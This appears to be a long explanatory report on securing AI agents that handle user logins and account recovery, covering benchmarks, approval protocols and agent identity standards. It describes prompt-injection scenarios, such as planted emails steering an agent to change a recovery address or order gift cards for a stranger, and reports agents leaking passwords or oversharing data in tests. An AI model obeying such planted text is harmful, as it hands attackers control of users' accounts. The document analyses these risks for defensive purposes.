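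Google words its promises more loosely. Gemini "aims to ask" before it submits a web form or changes the user's data, and "may ask" the user to take over when a site requires a new account. Chrome also has a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. According to 9to5Google, it compares addresses with a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical sites, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Planted text can't override the list, but the list won't protect the security settings of a user's account at an ordinary shop.

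When an agent hands a login over to its user, she may trust a fake page that the agent has brought her to. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, a second model looks for signs of phishing before the sign-in form appears, and OpenAI shows the user the website's address and a preview of the form. She can still approve a convincing fake, but she has a chance to check the address, which the agent may not have done.

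None of the three companies' rules mentions a reset email that nobody requested. Anthropic's ban on "completing instructions from emails or web content" would cover it, as would OpenAI's rule that text on the screen doesn't count as permission. Both rules are general, so the agent has to recognise a routine message from a real shop as an instruction it should ignore.

Circle instructs agents that operate its wallet to log in by asking the user for her email address and then for the code. It forbids them to store, log or display the code beyond its immediate use. Each code has a short prefix, and the wallet program checks that the prefix matches the current request. An agent can read the spending limits without a code, but to change them it has to confirm the new values with the user and get a code from her. These rules on spending limits follow the same logic as the third question.

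However, she supplies the code by typing it into the conversation, which OpenAI tells its users never to do. Circle's wallet runs from the command line and has no separate form like the one in ChatGPT's cloud browser. To change limits, the agent also writes the code to a temporary file, and a script passes it to the wallet program. The leftover copies matter little, since the code works only once. The habit is more worrying, because someone who regularly gives her agent codes may also give it one when a planted email has led it to ask. Circle's instructions tell the agent to ask her for the code but don't forbid it to look in her mailbox.

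### How reliably agents follow rules

The benchmark that Meller described in February 2026 tested eight models in 30 simulated office scenarios with email, a web browser and a password vault. In most scenarios, the agent ran into danger while carrying out a reasonable request from the user, without anyone trying to override its instructions. When the models had no special guidance, their average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model made critical failures in every run, such as typing a password into a phishing page, and the average was about 12 per run.

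All eight models failed one scenario every time. The user asked the agent to forward notes from a planning meeting to a colleague, and the agent did so without comment, even though the notes contained database passwords and access keys. An agent could leak a login code in a long email thread the same way if it doesn't consider what the text gives access to.

After the models received 1Password's 1,200-word guide, six of the eight caught the passwords in every run, and overall scores rose to between 95% and 99%. One of the guide's rules was to read content before sharing it. These results are encouraging for a rule built on a few questions, although the scenarios Meller describes don't include account recovery or OAuth consent. Much newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

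In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published a joint test of how agents handle data (Singapore AISI, 2026). They ran three agents through the same scenarios, modelled on real use, and none completed every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the task but opened information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. A user who checks only whether the task was finished would not notice these failures.

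### Low attack rates and repeated attempts

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes prompt injection as the area where the model's safety as an agent improved most. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that resistance improved in those models too.

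No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result but doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because future attackers will look for methods the testers didn't try.

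A low rate also adds up when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table also includes the upper limit that Anthropic reported for Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8, treated here as a rate per attempt.

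| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 8% | 55% |
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model, against which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. (This 63% matches the one in the table by coincidence.) VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with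 added safeguards.

The formula predicts too many successes here, probably because the attempts resemble one another. If one version of a trick fails on a model, the next version will often fail for the same reason. A developer may also notice many similar attacks and block them.

But the formula can make users look safer than they are. An attacker can run the same agent on his own computer, try thousands of emails there, and send the customer only the one that worked. She receives a single attempt, but it may be far more likely to succeed than the average attempt reported in a system card. The same email may then work on many other users of that agent. Because a user can lose her account through one failure, a low average rate is a poor reason to let the model alone decide whether to change a recovery address.

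### The cost of stopping

If agents stop at every login, people may find them useless. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) describes a user who, when her agent reaches a login page, must either give it her password or stop and do the task herself. An agent that waits for her at each site can't compare her energy tariffs overnight. OpenAI's original ban on logins in ChatGPT's cloud browser lasted only until August, which suggests the ban had made the product much less useful.

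Frequent requests also make people careless. Suppose an agent logs in to ten sites a day, and the user changes a password, authenticator or recovery address about once a month. If the agent asked for approval at every login and every such change, she would get about 300 requests a month, and the one about the change would look much like the rest. If it asked only when a step changed who controlled an account, she would get about one request a month and would probably read it.

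Most logins can therefore go ahead without a decision each time, preferably with a password manager filling in the password so that the model never sees it. The agent can keep the strict checks for new authenticators, changes to passwords and recovery addresses, and permission grants that include email access. OpenAI's *Computer Use* similarly tells users of Codex, its coding agent, to stay present for account and security steps.

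A manipulated agent can still read private messages or order goods with a stored card during an ordinary session, so purchases and outgoing messages need their own confirmations. OpenAI's guide requires both confirmations. Google says Gemini is meant to ask before sending messages and may have the user complete a payment. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, but its permissions guide doesn't list sending messages among the actions that need explicit permission in every mode.

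The agent's software must also recognise which steps should be checked, which is difficult across thousands of websites with different settings pages. A shop can do this more easily because its server can identify a request to change a recovery address. The shop could then require confirmation even if the agent's software had missed the step, provided it could tell that the confirmation came from the customer.

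## Proving that a person approved, and not the agent

A shop that wants the customer to confirm a new recovery address usually shows her a button on its website or sends her a code to type there. An agent that operates her browser can press the button, and it can also type the code if it can read her messages. The shop's server receives the same data whether the customer or the agent responds.

### What a service can learn through the agent's machine

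*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) shows when a person can communicate securely with a server through a computer that an attacker controls. It was written with online banking and internet voting in mind, but a user whose agent obeys text planted by an attacker is in much the same position.

Their model has up to four parties: a human H, the computer P that she uses, a server S and a trusted device D. The attacker controls the computer, and the other parties follow the rules. The attacker can read and change anything that passes through the computer, but not what the other parties exchange directly. The human can't communicate directly with the server.

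The human can send, receive and compare messages, join them together, take them apart, and make up random values, but she can't encrypt or sign anything in her head. The researchers put no limit on her memory, which strengthens their negative results. They also assume at first that she and the server share no secret.

Suppose she has no trusted device and the shop asks her to approve a change. The argument that no procedure can work goes as follows:

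1. Everything the shop learns about her decision comes through the computer.
2. The computer can produce any message that she could, because she has no secret that it lacks. If she makes up a random value, the computer can make one up too, and the shop doesn't know which value to expect.
3. For every session in which she approves the change, there is therefore another possible session in which the computer sends equivalent messages by itself.
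4. The shop can't tell these sessions apart, so any rule that accepts her approval also accepts the computer's.

A second "Are you sure?" button or a box where she types "I agree" doesn't help, because the computer can complete those as well.

A secret shared in advance changes the result slightly. If she and the shop share two secrets that the computer has never had, she can send one of them to convey the other. But she can use the one she types only once, because the computer then has a copy. A password that she types every week in the agent's browser doesn't qualify, because the computer has already had it.

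This worst case assumes the attacker controls the whole computer. If an agent is confined to browser tabs, an approval window elsewhere on the computer, such as 1Password's, can serve as the trusted device, provided the agent can't reach it. The behavioural tests described earlier can also help a service judge whether a person approved, but they don't prove it.

### What a trusted device has to do

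A person with a trusted device can communicate securely to the server in two situations. Either the device can show her information and she can get a message to the server, or she can enter information into the device and the device can get a message to the server. The messages may still pass through the computer.

Even a sheet of paper can be a trusted device. Basin and colleagues give the example of an internet election in which each voter receives a private sheet with a random code for each candidate and types in the code for her choice. The computer can't match that code to a candidate or compute the code for another one.

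A sheet works only for choices printed on it in advance, whereas a new recovery address could be anything. If a person writes the message herself, the device must receive it too. Otherwise, the device's code can't depend on the address, so the computer can keep the code she typed and replace the address. A shared password doesn't solve this, because she can't do the cryptography that would tie the password to the address.

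The researchers describe a solution that uses a device with a small screen, connected to the computer. The device shares a secret key k with the server. Applied to a new recovery address m, it works like this:

1. The customer types m into the computer, which passes it to the device.
2. The device displays m and a code c = h(k, m), where h is a hash function.
3. If the address is correct, she types c into the computer.
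4. The computer sends m and c to the server, which computes h(k, m) itself and compares the result with c.

If the computer gives the device a different address, she can see it on the screen. If the computer changes the address later, the code no longer matches, and the computer can't compute a new code without k. The researchers proved this with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. The computer can still read the address, but the approval doesn't need to be secret.

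### How the usual methods compare

For each method, it matters whether the agent can read the secret, whether it can trigger the request, and whether the person sees what she is approving. Triggering a request may be harmless, since she may want the agent to start the process, but a misled agent could also send her a harmful request.

| Method | Can the agent read the secret? | Can the agent trigger the request? | Does it show what is being approved? |
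|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Yes, if it can read her mail | Yes | Only if the service describes the action in the email and she reads it |
| Texted code | Yes, if her texts appear on a computer it operates | Yes | Only if the service describes the action in the text and she reads it |
| Authenticator app | Not on a separate phone, but yes if a password manager it can open holds the seed | It can bring up the page that asks for a code | No |
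| Push approval | Not unless it can operate the phone | Yes, perhaps repeatedly | Depends on the message |
| Passkey | No, the key stays hidden | Yes, but she has to unlock the passkey | It identifies the website but may not show the action |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes, but someone has to touch the key | No |
| Device with its own screen | Not if it is separate from the agent's machine | Yes | Yes, if the details fit on the screen |

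NIST's rules on out-of-band authentication cover several of these methods. In out-of-band authentication, the service uses a second channel to reach a specific physical device that the user controls. Email doesn't qualify, which makes sense here because a mailbox isn't tied to one device and an agent may have it open.

NIST allows texts and phone calls but classes them as "restricted", a status it gives to no other method. A service that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative, explain the risks to users and plan for when NIST no longer accepts them. Before sending a code, it should consider warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card.

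NIST's rules allow both channels to end on the same device if the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. A laptop that shows her texts to an agent fails this condition. The shop can't directly tell that the laptop shows them, because it sent the code to a phone number.

NIST treats intent as a separate property. A login shows intent if the user has to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button. This makes it harder for software on the user's computer to use an authenticator without the user's knowledge. Face recognition alone may not show intent, because a phone's camera can capture the user's face while they are doing something else. In that case, NIST also requires a tap or a similar action.

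### Why a passkey stops a fake site but may not show the action

A fake site can pass a typed code to the real one and log in, because typing a code doesn't tie it to a particular session. NIST recognises two methods as resistant to this kind of phishing. With channel binding, the user's device signs an identifier of the encrypted connection. With name binding, the proof works only for the website's verified domain name. Passkeys use name binding, through a web standard called WebAuthn. NIST considers channel binding more secure because it works even against an impostor who has obtained a certificate for the real site's name.

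Neither method helps if the agent is on the real site. Suppose a planted message leads the agent to enter an attacker's recovery address in the shop's settings. The shop asks for the customer's passkey, and her device prompts her to unlock it. The explanation for the request is on the web page, in a browser the agent operates. She may think she is logging in to check an order. She unlocks the passkey, the signature is valid, and the shop changes the address.

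The shop could compute the passkey's challenge from the new address and a random number. The signature would then cover that address, and the agent couldn't use the signature for a different one. But a challenge is a string of meaningless characters, so the customer still wouldn't see the address. A secure approval needs both a signature that covers the details and a trustworthy way to show them to the customer.

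A passkey still prevents the agent from acting alone if unlocking it takes something the agent doesn't have, such as the user's fingerprint. A PIN typed on the agent's machine gives less protection, because the agent may learn it. Some authenticators report whether the user unlocked them, and NIST tells services to treat the login as single-factor if the user didn't. A shop that wants evidence that a person approved a new recovery address should check whether the authenticator reported an unlock before making the change.

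### The European rule for payments

Banks in the European Union already have to tie approvals to particular transactions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) normally requires a customer who makes an online payment to use at least two factors, which produce an authentication code. The bank must tell her the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank must also protect the information on her screen from tampering throughout the process. The Commission justified the rule by citing the higher risk of fraud in remote payments.

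If the customer approves a €40 payment to a shop and her agent then changes the amount to €400, the bank must reject the code. The agent would have to request a new approval that displayed €400.

The regulation lets banks choose the technology. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has said that the code doesn't have to be computed on the customer's own device. A bank might therefore compute it on a server and text it to her with the amount and payee, as the EBA's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* describes. She would see what she was approving, but an agent that reads her texts could use the code without her.

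A separate device keeps the code away from the agent but may show the user less of what they are approving. According to a question submitted to the EBA, some hardware tokens accept only digits, so they can't compute a code over a full international account number, which includes letters. An email address would cause the same problem.

The rule about amounts and payees applies only to payments. For other risky actions online, the European Commission's regulation requires two factors and a code that works once, but the code doesn't have to depend on the details of the action. A bank could therefore comply and still accept a code for a change of contact address after an agent had altered the new address. Extending the rule to account changes would be straightforward, since the code could depend on the new address instead of the payee.

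### Sending the request to another device

OpenID's CIBA standard (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) sends an approval request directly to the user's phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, distinguish the device where someone uses a service from the device where she approves the request. She may not control the first device, which could be a petrol pump or a bank teller's computer. It could also be a cloud browser that her agent operates.

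The process has four steps:

1. The service, called the client, identifies itself to an identity provider and sends it a request. The request states which user it concerns, what access the service wants and, optionally, a short message.
2. The provider returns a reference number and contacts the user's phone.
3. She logs in on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the service receives its tokens. It can ask the provider repeatedly whether they are ready, wait for a notification and then collect them, or have the provider send them directly.

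The request never passes through the user's browser, so the agent can't alter it on the way. The identity app itsme offers a login based on this standard.

The optional message, called the binding message, is meant to appear on both devices to show the user that they are part of the same transaction. The standard suggests a short random value. A user who sees "K7P2" on both her laptop and her phone can tell that the two requests match, but not that the request would change her recovery address.

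ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires a readable statement of purpose in this field. But Transmit Security, which sells login software, limits the field to 20 characters and doesn't allow spaces or the @ sign, so the field can't hold an email address.

The shop should write the message itself, from the request that its server is about to carry out. Otherwise, if the agent's maker is the client, a manipulated agent might be able to supply the text and describe a change of recovery address as a delivery confirmation.

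CIBA can start without any action by the user, so someone who knows her email address might be able to trigger an approval request on her phone. The standard lets providers require a secret user code before they send anything to the phone, which keeps strangers from bothering her. The code gives less protection against her own agent, which can reuse it if she has ever typed it in the browser the agent operates.

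### Confirming one change of recovery address

Suppose the customer tells her agent to update the recovery address on her shop account. She already has the shop's app on her phone. The app created a private key, which stays on the phone, and gave the shop the matching public key. The agent runs on her laptop and can't operate the phone.

The agent enters the new address in the account settings. The shop's server recognises this as a change that needs her approval, so it saves the request without acting on it and sends the details to her phone. The app displays:

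> Change the recovery address for your shop account?
>
> From: rosa@example.com
>
> To: rosa.new@example.org
>
> Anyone who can read mail at the new address will be able to reset your password.

She checks the new address, taps "Approve" and unlocks the key with her fingerprint. The phone then signs a record M of everything that defines the request:

M = (account, action, old address, new address, random number, expiry time)

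signature = Sign(private key, M)

The shop checks the signature with the public key and compares M with the saved request. If they match and the request hasn't expired, the shop makes exactly that change and marks the random number as used.

If planted text leads the agent to enter an attacker's address, that address appears on her phone and she can refuse. If the agent changes the address after she approves, the new request doesn't match the signed record. The agent also can't reuse the signature later, because the random number works only once. The shop should still notify the old address, in case she approved by mistake.

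The protection depends on the shop's rules for adding a phone. If a password and an emailed code are enough to register a new one, the agent could help an attacker register his own phone and approve the change on it. NIST treats even changing the phone number that receives codes as adding a new authenticator. The shop should ask for approval on the old phone before it accepts a new one. If she has lost the old phone, she needs account recovery, with the slower checks described earlier.

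### Approval fatigue

The example assumes that the customer reads the message. The 2015 model also assumes that people follow the procedure correctly. *Modeling human errors in security protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) covers the mistakes they make.

NIST has withdrawn one method because people were likely to approve requests without checking them. The user's phone and the login page each received a code, and the user was supposed to compare the two before tapping "Approve". In what NIST calls authentication fatigue attacks, attackers sent repeated requests until someone approved one to make them stop.

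NIST now requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other by typing or scanning it. Picking it from a short list doesn't count, because the user might guess. If the phone offers three numbers, a random tap is right a third of the time. After three requests, the chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. With a random six-digit code, a single guess has a one in a million chance of being right. NIST also recommends limiting the number of push requests since the user's last successful login.

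NIST gives no figures on how often people approve false requests, and the attacks it describes came from strangers, so its account is only indirect evidence about requests from a person's own agent. The habit of approving may be stronger with an agent, because the user will want to approve most of its requests.

Having the user copy a code from the screen to her phone also works less well with an agent. It stops a stranger because she can't see the code on his screen. Her own agent can read the code on the page and tell her to type it in, and she has little reason to be suspicious. Typing the code shows that she took part in the session, but not that she understood the request.

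One way to reduce fatigue is to ask the user for approval only when a step changes who controls an account. In the earlier example, that would save the user about 50 minutes of reading a month, at ten seconds per request.

European payment law similarly lets a bank skip the second factor for payments to people on the customer's list of trusted payees, but the customer must use it to create or change the list. The bank may also skip it for remote payments of up to €30, as long as such payments since the last full check stay within a limit on either their total value or their number. These exemptions are a precedent for asking less often, but they don't show that people read requests more carefully as a result.

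More specific requests should help too, especially when the customer can check the details against what she already knows. She knows her own email address, so she has a good chance of noticing a stranger's. But an attacker could register an address that differs from hers by one letter, which is easy to miss on a small screen. She may find it harder to judge a list of permissions for an unfamiliar program.

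The shop could have her type a new recovery address on the phone instead of approving one the agent entered. The agent could still open the right settings page but couldn't choose the address. This takes longer than tapping a button, but few people change a recovery address often enough to mind.

### People without a second device

Some people have only a phone, and their agent may run on it. If the agent can read and tap everything on the screen, the phone is the untrusted computer in Basin and colleagues' model and can't also be the trusted device. European banks that rely on phones must use a separate secure environment on the phone and check for tampering. That environment would help only if the agent couldn't operate the approval screen.

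Some people share a phone, so an approval may come from another member of the household unless the app also checks who is using the phone. Others live in places without mobile coverage, which is one reason NIST requires an alternative to texted codes.

A planned EU Payment Services Regulation would go further. Banks would have to provide authentication free of charge, adapt it for vulnerable users and not make it depend solely on a smartphone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. On 2 November, Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council had adopted its position 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but that Parliament had not yet voted and nothing was law.

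A security key needs no phone contract and can show that someone was present. But a key without a screen can't show the customer the new recovery address. Paper codes can't protect a new address either, though they work well for fixed choices. A shop could post the customer a sheet with one code that freezes her account and another that cancels a pending change of recovery address. A misled agent couldn't turn the first code into the second, and it couldn't read a sheet she kept in a drawer.

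The shop could then let her change the address without a second device but wait several days before applying the change. It would announce the change by post as well as by email, since the agent might archive an email. If she hadn't asked for the change, she could stop it by entering the cancellation code. An agent that controlled her computer could still keep the code from reaching the shop, so she should be able to use it from any computer or by phone.

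## Standards that give an agent its own identity

When an agent uses its user's password or cookies, it looks like the user to the service. A shop could set stricter rules for agents, such as never letting them change a recovery address, but it would first have to know which requests came from agents. Several groups are working on standards that would let an agent identify itself and show whose permission it has.

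### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways for one party to act for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 8693. With impersonation, an agent receives some of the user's rights, and services can't distinguish it from the user when it uses those rights. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user. The rights may be identical in both cases. An impersonation token can be limited to certain actions, a short time or a single use, so it isn't necessarily more powerful than a delegation token.

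Suppose the customer lets an agent reorder her groceries. The shop gives it an access token in a common format, the JSON Web Token, which is a signed list of facts called claims. The two kinds of token differ in one claim:

| Claim | What it records | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | Who issued the token | The shop's login system | The shop's login system |
| aud | Which service should accept it | The shop's order system | The shop's order system |
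| sub (subject) | Whose rights the token carries | customer-4821 | customer-4821 |
| act (actor) | Who is using those rights | Absent | grocery-agent-17 |
| scope | Which actions it allows | Read and place orders | Read and place orders |
| exp | When it expires | In one hour | In one hour |

The signature covers every claim, so the agent can't delete its own name from the token without making the token invalid.

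An agent's program can get the delegation token through token exchange:

1. It sends the shop's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, a subject token that represents the customer and an actor token that represents the agent. It can also state where it wants to use the new token and for what.
2. The server checks both tokens. The customer's token may contain a "may_act" claim, which lists who is allowed to act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.
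3. If the server's policy allows the request, it issues a new token with the customer as subject and the agent as actor.

If the program sends no actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if the program sends one, the server may leave the agent out of the token it issues. A shop that supports RFC 8693 may therefore not know which requests come from agents.

### What a shop can do with the agent's name

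A shop that finds an actor in the token can refuse to change a password, recovery address or authenticator, even if the scope allows the change. It can also base its decision on the identities of both the agent and the user. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group whose contributors include Google, Amazon and IBM, gives the example of an invoice agent. The agent may make a payment only if it is acting for an accounts analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. The same agent could not make any payments for someone in marketing.

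Naming the agent also improves the shop's records. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. If someone later disputes an order, the log can't show whether the user or her agent placed it. With an actor claim, the shop can record both the user and the agent that acted for her.

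The third benefit is that the shop can cancel one agent's access without affecting anything else. An ordinary OAuth grant partly allows this, because the shop knows which program holds each grant. But one company may run many agents under a single program identifier, and a customer may use several of them. If each agent has its own identifier, she can revoke access for one that placed a wrong order and keep the one that tracks her parcels.

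All this depends on the agent using a token. An agent in the customer's browser sends her session cookie, which has no actor claim, and South concedes that services can hardly tell such an agent from its user. A rule against agents changing passwords could even make matters worse if a refused agent opens the settings page in her browser and tries again there. The shop would still need to ask for approval on her phone before any change to a recovery address, whether or not the request appears to come from an agent.

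### The main proposals

South's paper, published in October 2025, is a set of recommendations and not a standard, although the OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard. The paper builds on "authenticated delegation", a design that South and other researchers published earlier that year to add agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation. In his view, existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present, but less well when a task crosses organisations, runs for days or serves several people. One of his examples is a finance chief's agent that answers questions in a group chat. The agent has the chief's access to salary records, and no standard method limits its answers to what everyone in the chat may see.

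*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way for users to consent to a particular agent. The program requesting access would name the agent when it asked the user for permission, and the agent would prove its identity when the program collected the access token. The token would record the chain of delegation from the user to the agent. This addresses a gap, since consent screens usually name only the program. But no IETF working group adopted the draft, and it expired on 26 February 2026.

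*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is less ambitious and has had more success. Its authors, who work at six companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, describe how to combine existing protocols rather than proposing a new one. Each agent gets a unique identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key, and uses OAuth to obtain access for a user. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so that planted text can't make it reveal them. An IETF working group on software identity adopted the draft, and IETF records show that a working-group version had replaced it by September 2026. Adoption means the group is developing the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

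A third IETF proposal is meant mainly for workplaces. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, start from the fact that many employees log in to all their applications through one identity provider. Suppose an employee's agent needs data from the company's chat application:

1. The employee logs in to the agent through the identity provider, which gives the agent's program a signed statement of who she is.
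2. The program sends this statement back to the provider and asks for access to the chat application.
3. If company policy allows it, the provider issues a signed grant addressed to the chat application's authorisation server.
4. That server checks the grant, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

The company's policy replaces the employee's consent, so she never sees a consent screen from the chat application and nobody can trick her into approving one. At Vercel, an employee gave an AI product broad permissions. A system like this could have let the company decide instead, as long as it also blocked the ordinary consent route. Parecki and colleagues have developed the proposal in the IETF's OAuth working group since September 2025, and it is still a draft. The version of 21 May 2026 was due to expire on 22 November, after the usual six months for such drafts.

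This grant is useful for agents, but it doesn't require a program to identify one. A program may include an actor token in its request, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for handling it to later extensions. They warn that without such rules, a program could combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's token and make the agent appear to have authority nobody gave it.

The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, originally had no authentication, but its developers later adopted OAuth with PKCE. South notes that this covers the connection between the agent's program and the tool's server, but not the connection from that server to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub. When he wrote, developers usually built that part themselves. He also criticises the protocol's method of self-registration, which has since been deprecated, because it produced large numbers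 of programs that nobody could trace to a responsible person or company. Alternatively, a program's maker can publish the program's details at a web address that serves as its identifier. This shows who made the program, but South considers it insufficient to identify an individual agent.

These proposals put the agent's name in different places. RFC 8693 puts it in the actor claim. Kasselman and colleagues put it in "client_id", the claim that identifies the program. South accepts either the actor claim or another called "azp". Parecki and colleagues warn that the program's identity "is also not a substitute for actor identity", although Parecki and Campbell are also among Kasselman's co-authors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft from April, proposes one consistent format. Without a shared format, a shop that checks only the actor claim would mistake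 some agents for customers.

### NIST's project and the coalition's guidance

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate agent identity with commercially available products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists standards the project might use, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and the Model Context Protocol. Many of its questions concern problems raised in earlier sections, including how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to connect its identity to that of a person who approves something, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

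The comment period ended on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. These helped shape a demonstration project, which the notice still described as planned. Companies that want a practice guide from NIST will have to wait for the project to produce one.

Private users may have to wait longer for these standards. Booth and colleagues chose to begin with agents inside organisations, where managers can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. They left out external agents from untrusted sources and said that later work could cover agents that belong to individuals. The first project therefore doesn't cover a customer who uses her own assistant at a shop.

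The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, approved in March, is also written for organisations. It advises them to give every agent a distinct identity, short-lived permissions and an owner, and to extend their existing login systems. A company can do this because it can keep a register of its agents and has staff to maintain it, but a private user has neither and may not know what each of her assistants can still access.

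### A named agent meets a forgotten password

Suppose the customer has forgotten her shop password, but her grocery agent has a valid token that names them both. The agent can keep ordering groceries without a password reset because its token doesn't depend on her remembering the password. This is an advantage of delegation over giving an agent the password, since an agent that never logs in as the user has fewer reasons to start a reset.

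But if she wants to log in herself, or must log in to renew the agent's expired permission, someone has to recover the account. The shop's reset form takes an email address, not a token. If the agent can read her mail, it can fill in the form, open the link and set a new password without presenting the token that carries its name. Even a strict rule against agents changing passwords won't apply, because the shop sees only an anonymous visitor with a valid link.

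Each proposal has something that bears on the case:

| Proposal | Nearest provision | What it leaves to existing recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | The shop can see that an agent is using the token | The whole process, since a reset form doesn't ask for a token |
| OpenID Foundation paper (South) | The agent can request the user's approval on another device | How a user who can't log in proves who she is |
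| Identity assertion grant (Parecki and colleagues) | The identity provider can demand a fresh login | What happens if she has forgotten that password too |
| Agent authentication draft (Kasselman and colleagues) | Users should log in with a passkey or similar when they delegate | What happens if she loses the passkey |
| Model Context Protocol (as South describes it) | A tool can send the user to a separate web page for sensitive steps | What the page should ask her to prove |
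| Coalition for Secure AI | High-impact or irreversible actions should require a person or a further check | Which evidence shows that the person owns the account |
| NIST's planned project (Booth and colleagues) | It will apply NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines where relevant | The guidelines' own recovery rules, written for people |

None of these standards sets out a recovery procedure for an account that an agent uses. This makes some sense, because recovery depends on whether a person owns the account, and an agent's credentials can't prove that. But even an agent with a strong identity of its own can still use the older method of recovering the account by email.

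The agent's name could be more useful to the mail provider than to the shop. If the agent reads mail with a token that names it, the provider can tell that the reader is an agent, and could hide reset links from all agents while still showing them to the customer. The provider would still have difficulty recognising reset emails, but shops could make this easier by adding a standard label to them. However, an agent that opened the customer's webmail with the customer's own cookies would still see the links.

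Identity standards can also help after an account is recovered. Kasselman and colleagues describe a system through which one service can warn others that a session has ended or an account is at risk. Any service that receives the warning must promptly stop accepting the affected tokens. Without such a system, some tokens could remain valid, because exchanging one token for another under RFC 8693 creates no lasting link between them, and cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second. An intruder who exchanged a stolen token just before the customer recovered her account could keep using the new token until it expired. Token lifetimes vary, and the RFC's own samples include one that lasts a minute and another that lasts an hour.

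### A named agent can still be misled

If the customer asks for coffee, the agent sends the shop an order with a token that identifies the customer and the agent. If an email planted by a stranger leads the agent to order gift cards for that stranger, the agent sends the same token, and every claim in it is still true. The shop can find out afterwards which agent placed the order, but it can't tell from the token that a stranger chose what to buy.

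Stronger proof of identity doesn't change this. For high-risk agents, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking that the running software matches a signed list of approved code and models. This would catch an attacker who had replaced the model, but an agent that had read a malicious email would still pass because its code and model are the approved ones. The coalition lists this kind of attack as a threat, and its main answer is to limit what each agent is allowed to do.

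A signed record of what the user asked for addresses the problem more directly. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's instruction, such as permission to buy a coffee machine for under €200, in a signed "Intent Mandate". A second record, the "Cart Mandate", holds her approval of a particular purchase. An agent may sign the Cart Mandate for her if the purchase meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. A shop that compared the two could refuse an order for gift cards, which wouldn't meet those conditions.

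This helps more when the instruction is specific. Changing the recovery address would not violate any condition in "Deal with my email." The protocol is also for payments, not account settings. The equivalent for a new recovery address would be a signed record of that address, which the customer's phone produces when she approves the change there.

### Agents that pass authority to other agents

A personal assistant may give part of a job to another agent. For example, it might ask a travel agent to book a train, and the travel agent might ask a third agent to pay. RFC 8693 can record this by putting one actor claim inside another:

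sub: customer; act: payment agent (act: travel agent (act: personal assistant))

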